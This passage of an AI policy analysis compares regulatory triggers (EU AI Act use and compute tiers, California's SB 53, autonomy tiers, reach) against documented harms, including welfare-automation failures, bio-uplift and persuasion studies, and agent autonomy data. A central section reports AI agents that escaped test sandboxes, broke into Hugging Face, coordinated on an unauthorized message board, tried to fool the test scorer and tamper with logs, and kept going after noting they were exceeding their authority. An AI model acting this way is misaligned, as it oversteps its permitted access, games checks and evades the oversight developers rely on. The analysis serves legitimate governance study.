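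A model that learns from past cases counts as AI, and Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The authority could not have used the filter in Article 6(3), because the model profiled applicants. It would have had to check the training data for bias, document the model and make sure officials could understand its output. But these duties do not apply until December 2027. If the authority were still using the same model, it would have until August 2030 to comply.

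Even then, the Act would have addressed only part of the harm. Dutch officials demanded the whole benefit back from parents who had made small mistakes or could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs. An unbiased model would have selected different families to check, but officials would still have applied the same repayment rule.

Compute thresholds miss both cases by a wide margin. Robodebt divided 433,000 incomes by 26, which takes 433,000 operations, and the lowest of the EU's compute figures is 10^23. Under the Future of Life Institute's count, the Dutch model falls in RT-0, which carries no duties, because the model was narrow and inaccurate and left the decision to officials. Robodebt would also be in RT-0, or in RT-1 if an assessor regarded sending debt notices as a complex action in the real world.

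### Help with biological weapons

A model that only answers questions could still help someone make a dangerous virus. The best evidence on how much such help matters comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

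Seventy-six randomly chosen participants could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
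| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, and the difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models also got further in most tasks, even if they did not finish. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

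The trial does not show that such models are harmless. So few people finished that the researchers had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Developers have since released much stronger models. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

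For a regulator, the trial's more useful finding is the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, so an assessor relying on those tests would rate them high on intelligence. The trial suggests that this rating can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

Use-based tiers do little about this danger, because Annex III does not list making a virus as a use and no provider would advertise it. A compute threshold works better. The developers in the trial do not publish their training compute, but the EU's upper tier is meant for models like theirs and requires providers to assess and reduce such risks before release. The threshold would miss a small specialized model with the same capability, which would also rank low in the institute's count.

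The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with biological weapons, but SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from other sources. A developer therefore has to judge how much help its model gives beyond what the internet already provides. The trial measured this by giving both groups internet access, but few developers will repeat it for every model, because it took eight weeks, a laboratory and 153 volunteers.

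### Persuasion

Language models can also change people's opinions without acting on their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

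| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Canvassers who had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

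When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation may therefore matter little, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences depend on how often people talk to AI. This supports a reach threshold, preferably one that counts hours of use as well as users.

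The EU AI Act's use-based high-risk tier covers systems intended to influence elections or people's votes, so a campaign's persuasion bot could be high-risk. The tier doesn't cover a bot that raises money for a charity, and a company that wants to change opinions about immigration between elections could argue that its bot isn't covered either. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation is narrower and hardly fits a bot that persuades people with arguments.

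Both bots would have to tell people that they are AI. This requirement applies to the right product at the right time but may have no effect, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants also could not protect themselves by spotting false claims, since inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

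Training compute does not explain the AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Limiting the length and speed of messages might therefore reduce the advantage, but none of the schemes requires this.

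The state laws put large frontier developers in the top tier and require them to assess catastrophic risk, but their definition of that risk does not cover changing voters' minds. The EU's Code of Practice is broader and requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess harmful manipulation. Both place the duty on the model's developer, and the state laws place none on the campaign that writes the instructions and chooses the audience.

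### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

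No person had told the agents to attack anyone. Many were stuck on test tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved and went looking for the answers elsewhere. Some continued even after noting in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and data. The agents also entered a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

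Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in his summary of the report that about 1,200 agents in separate environments shared an unauthorized message board. The agents tried for days to trick the program that scored the test, and also tried to tamper with logs.

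There were other such cases that year. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered this.

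These incidents expose a weakness in measures of autonomy based on design. The settings of OpenAI's test gave agents no internet access and, in many cases, no permission to communicate with one another. On the scale that Cihon and colleagues use to score an agent's environment, this is close to the least autonomous level. But the agents were much more capable than their permissions suggested, and that capability let them exceed those permissions.

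### Which laws applied in July 2026

The incident happened during internal testing, which many AI rules barely cover. Developers may use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Applied to the internal test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk uses | No | No listed use |
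| EU rules for systemic-risk models | Yes, but without fines until August 2 | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, but the duty to report is doubtful |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | – |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | – |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | No, the internal model had no public users |

#### California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers internal use of models. A large frontier developer's safety framework must address, among other things, the risk that a model used internally gets around the people or software overseeing it. But OpenAI did not need to publish a transparency report, because it had not released the model, and letting outsiders test a model does not count as release.

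It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that it arguably did not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could have applied.

The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The reports of August 26 strengthen the case that they did, because they describe attempts to fool the scoring program and alter logs. However, fooling a test's scoring program is not necessarily the same as escaping the developer's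 monitoring.

The deception must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena regard this as the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in losses. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can take dangerous actions without human direction, and a regulator could cite that description as evidence of increased risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) takes the narrower view that the law did not cover the incident, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls a mistake.

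If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from the discovery to report the incident. It connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, so a report due by August 4 would have added little to what the state could already read in the news. The report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public has no right to see it, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect.

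#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web, these duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI's internal model never was. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

This reading is in some tension with the Commission's view that a provider's duties can begin during training. The two are compatible if the developer later sells the model, but a developer that never intends to sell it may never become its provider. That argument would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if the model was already available in the EU, although its agents played a smaller part.

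The voluntary Code of Practice may fill some of the gap. Its commitments on incidents apply throughout a model's lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and OpenAI has signed it. The Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These categories leave out cases like the German wiki, where the agents behaved in a way nobody had intended but stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so no deadline clearly applied. OpenAI eventually filed a report about the wiki with the Commission, which has not disclosed when it arrived.

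#### Reporting by whoever notices first

In both incidents, someone else noticed before OpenAI's leadership understood what was happening. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A reporting duty that binds only the developer helps little until the developer knows it has something to report. California also lets the public submit reports, but a victim may not know that a frontier model was responsible.

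#### Proposed changes

OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the wiki incident, where the agents took no confidential information.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, under which an incident qualifies if it would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An unexpected ability or a failed safeguard would qualify even if it caused no harm. They would combine this test with periodic reports on unreleased models. The test would cover the wiki, but developers would have to guess which events a regulator might find informative. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency define and update the categories.

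The institute's tiers would have applied earliest. At RT-3, OpenAI would have needed approval for a safety and security plan before training the model. The plan would presumably have said that the test environments had no internet access, because OpenAI believed this. An experienced examiner might have asked what else those environments were connected to, but might also have approved the plan.

### Harms against triggers

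The table shows which triggers catch each documented harm, and adds the companion chatbot. "Yes" means that a tier applies and at least one of its duties is aimed at the harm.

| Harm | EU use | EU compute | State laws | A-G-I tiers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts based on averaged income (Australia) | No tier: not AI | No tier | No tier | RT-0 or RT-1 | No tier |
| Biased selection of benefit claims (Netherlands) | Yes, but late | No tier | No tier | RT-0: no duties | No tier |
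| Expert help with a biological weapon | No listed use | Yes, for large models | Yes, for large developers | Yes, but weak for narrow models | Duties come after release |
| Political persuasion | Only if meant to influence votes | Yes, through the Code | Duties miss the harm | Only if it counts as major harm | Yes, but after release |
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Only a notice that it is AI | No upper tier | No tier | RT-1: an audit | Yes in China, doubtful in the EU |
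| Break-in during an internal test | No tier | Disputed | Yes, but reporting is doubtful | Yes, before training | No tier |

The number of cells marked "yes" is not a reliable way to pick the best trigger, because it depends on which harms get their own rows. With five kinds of unfair decision and one kind of cyberattack, the use-based tier would come out far ahead. The count also unfairly favors the institute's tiers, which have not been put into practice, so no company has yet found a way around them and no authority has run short of staff to enforce them.

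A more serious problem is that a tier's duties may not prevent a harm even when they apply. OpenAI was subject to California's full duties, including those on internal use, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies may also fail to do what the law requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Conversely, no AI tier applied to Robodebt, but the scheme was already illegal under Australian welfare law, and enforcing that law sooner would have prevented much of the harm.

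Judging a duty requires asking what someone would have done differently because of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed within days.

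A rule requiring such sightings to be reported to the person who can stop a test might well have prevented the attack. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance and how it responds to critical incidents, but lets the company decide what to report and to whom. California could add such a rule without changing the law's compute or revenue threshold.

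## Whether autonomy tiers still separate products when most are agents

A regulator learns something from a tier scheme only if products fall into different tiers. The table compares two invented markets under a law with four autonomy tiers.

| Market | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| Crowded | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% | About 1 bit |

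The last column uses a formula from information theory,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of products in tier i. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The even market gives 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, and the crowded one gives

2 × (0.05 × 4.32) + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.80 × 0.32 ≈ 1.02 bits.

If every product were in the top tier, the figure would be zero. Two products picked at random are in different tiers 75 percent of the time in the even market, but only about 35 percent in the crowded one.

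If nearly all products fall in the same tier, regulators cannot use the tiers to distinguish between them, however accurately assessors measure autonomy. But an even spread alone does not make a scheme good, because sorting products by the first letter of their names might also spread them evenly, and regulators would learn nothing about risk from it.

### How common agents have become

The share of AI products that are agents depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts only products that make at least three tool calls by themselves, can change things on a computer and can handle general tasks. They must also reach at least L2 on the scale of user roles, the level at which user and agent plan and act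 together.

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Their index shows how autonomous prominent agents have become, but it cannot show how common agents are because they selected for autonomy.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
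| Business platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs an agent, often L3 to L5 once it runs |

Types of product still differ in autonomy, but a single product can cover most of the scale. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same assistant at L3 to L5. Breeze, an agent platform from the software company HubSpot, ranges from L1 to L3 while a customer sets up an agent and reaches L5 when a database change starts the agent automatically. A law that rated each product by its highest level would put many of these different products at the top of the scale.

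Some of the 30 products were not agents when they launched. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both launched in 2022 and gained agent features later. Of the 30, 24 launched or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

Adoption has also grown, though the figures are rough. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62 percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, and "experimenting" can mean very little. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is stronger evidence. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the share of projects there with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

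Outsiders would struggle to check the tier of any of these products. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four products had safety documents about the agent itself, not just its underlying model. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit, so even a customer might lack the records needed to assign a tier based on actual use.

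### Today's assistants in the A-G-I tiers

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute named GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. ChatGPT Agent, one of the products in the index, has its own virtual browser and terminal, works through websites for the user and asks for approval at sensitive steps such as paying. It can therefore perform many-step tasks without significant oversight, which is the institute's test for strong autonomy. It is also general, and the institute already rated o3 as strong in intelligence. An assistant like this with a current leading model has all three properties, so it belongs in RT-3.

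The tiers would still separate such an assistant from AlphaFold, but not from most competing assistants. Learning whether a particular system is strong in autonomy provides one bit of information if half of all systems are, but only 0.29 bits if 95 percent are.

If RT-3 became crowded, its requirement of a formal proof would for now ban many of the most popular assistants. The institute might welcome that. But a regulator under pressure to keep these products on the market would be tempted to count one approval at checkout as "significant human oversight" and move them all to RT-2. RT-2 would then be just as crowded, with weaker duties.

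### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on autonomy in actual use, covering late 2025 and early 2026. It studied sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the records to protect privacy, so staff could not check most of them by hand.

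Most work that agents do without a person is brief. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, where a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's habits and the product's design contributed to the increase, as well as the models' capability.

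Supervision changes as users gain experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the numbers do not prove it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and nobody knows whether they were watching during the 91 percent of turns they did not interrupt.

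People were involved in 87 percent of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws requiring a person to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but radiologists and recruiters also followed wrong suggestions, which is an independent reason to doubt that constant approval works.

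### A tier that changes with each session

Anthropic describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system", because the model, the product and the user all shape it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but the user can switch this off, so a regulator could classify such a product in several ways.

Regulators could assign a product's tier by its default setting, which is easy to check before release. This would put Claude Code in a low tier, but the default doesn't reflect how experienced users run it in more than 40 percent of their sessions.

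**Classifying a product by its most autonomous setting** covers those sessions, but it also puts every agent with a similar setting in the top tier, even if customers never turn that setting on.

**By average use.** Suppose the upper tier begins when 30 percent of sessions run without approvals, and that the rate is 20 percent for new users and 40 percent for experienced ones. If experienced users account for a fifth of all sessions, the average is

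0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

Once they account for three-fifths, the figure is 32 percent, and the product enters the upper tier even though its developer has changed nothing. A successful advertising campaign could then attract enough beginners to move the product back out of that tier.

Lawmakers could attach duties to the setting that lets users switch off approvals, rather than classify the whole product. Any developer that offers this setting might, for example, have to log the agent's actions and provide a reliable stop button. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, although those four act on their own.

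### Whether a crowded top tier is a mistake

Defenders of autonomy tiers can reply that a crowded tier may be accurate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm, with the response to each chosen in advance. If most products become more dangerous, most of them belong in a high tier. Raising the threshold to spread products evenly again would weaken the duties just as risk increased.

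This reply works well for duties that companies can carry out themselves, such as keeping logs, but less well for duties that take up the regulator's time. An authority that can examine 50 products a year would need about five months to examine a top tier of 20, but 16 years for a tier of 800.

The reply also assumes that more autonomous systems cause more harm. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk.

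| Actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system works | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

These scores are rough, and some of the actions were probably simulations or security tests. But a tier based on autonomy alone would treat an agent sending meeting reminders more strictly than one handling reactive chemicals. If the top tier fills with agents like the one that sends reminders, its growth does not reflect a rise in risk.

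Compute thresholds also separate models less well over time, since more models exceed 10^25 FLOP as training runs grow, but lawmakers can always choose a higher number. A scale of human involvement has no level above an agent that works without anyone. Measures of capability, such as the time horizon, have no such upper limit.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Most of the laws compared so far do not single out agents. Singapore's digital ministry launched separate guidance for them in January 2026 and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. France's data protection authority has published a note on agents and personal data, according to Inside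 Global Tech.

The Singapore framework is advice to organizations, not a law with tiers. It applies to agents built on generative AI models, but the precautions it recommends depend on facts other than whether a product is an agent.

IMDA separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, much as Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency. IMDA lists autonomy as one of five risk factors that affect how likely harm is. Five others affect how severe the harm would be, including access to sensitive data and whether someone can undo the agent's actions.

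The framework's closest equivalent to a trigger applies to individual actions. IMDA recommends human approval for

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount.

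It also advises organizations to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal nominal approval.

### Possible repairs

#### Finer levels

Lawmakers could divide the crowded tier. Splitting the 80 percent in the first example equally among four new tiers would raise the information from 1.02 to 2.62 bits, if assessors could tell the new tiers apart. The low agreement among the researchers who scored the actions of AutoGen applications suggests that assessors would find this difficult.

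The drug company MSD shows that fine-grained levels can work inside an organization. It rates its own agents on five levels of agency, based on their permissions, data and human oversight. The lowest levels need only a light review. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it won't allow the highest levels until that software is in place. But MSD can inspect the agents it builds and gains little by rating them too low. A company facing legal duties could lower its product's level by adding a confirmation step that most users click through. The more levels there are, the more boundaries such a small change can cross.

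#### Permissions and irreversible actions

A law could instead attach duties to what an agent can or does change. Only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so people could examine those carefully and leave the rest alone. This split is useful even though it puts nearly all actions in one group, because the small group is the one that needs attention.

The trigger has to apply to each action rather than to each product. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a tier for every product capable of irreversible actions would again be crowded, because it would include most agents that can send email.

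Companies could avoid this trigger by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If payments above $1,000 need approval, an agent can pay $5,000 in ten installments of $500. A developer might also call a deletion reversible because a backup exists for an hour. Adding up related payments and setting a minimum time during which a "reversible" action can be undone would close these gaps.

Permissions are harder to determine for agents that operate a computer through its screen. IMDA notes that they can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser, so a list of their tools reveals little. An agent may also exceed its permissions, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

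#### Autonomy combined with stakes

The grid for medical software separates products by stakes as well as influence. Dayos, a company that automates office work, applies a similar idea to IT support requests. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic.

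| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

This split carries about 1.3 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three tiers. The shares are of requests at one company, not products on a market, so they show only that such a scheme can avoid crowding nearly everything into one tier.

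Dayos also bases an agent's autonomy on the risk of the task, whereas tiers are usually based on autonomy. A law built this way would limit autonomy for each kind of task, so it would not require measuring an agent's autonomy in advance.

Autonomy tiers are weak where they depend on how a company labels a task. Giving an employee access to a database could be called an "access request", which the agent handles without an engineer, or a "permission change", which it is not allowed to make. A company that wanted fewer reviews would choose the first label. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining tasks by their effects, such as who can see which data afterwards.

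Whether tiers separate products also depends on how a rule combines autonomy and stakes. Liu and colleagues put every L5 agent in their top tier, whatever its task, so adding the other dimensions cannot reduce the number of agents that autonomy alone puts there. Requiring both high autonomy and high stakes would make the tier smaller, but it would exempt a dangerous agent whose user approves everything without reading it.

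#### A threshold that moves with the market

Lawmakers could also define the upper tier as the most autonomous 10 percent of agents. The tier would then never include most agents, and the regulator could predict its workload. However, a company's duties would depend on what its competitors released, and an agent could leave the tier without becoming any safer.

A company could even push its own product out of the upper tier by releasing trivial agents. Suppose the tier covers the most autonomous 10% of a market of 200 agents, and a developer's main product ranks 15th. The developer then releases 30 agents that run all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. The market grows to 230 agents and the tier from 20 to 23, but the new agents take every place and the main product falls to 45th. A regulator could prevent this by ranking only agents with many users or broad permissions,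 but reach and access would then decide which agents the autonomy test covers.
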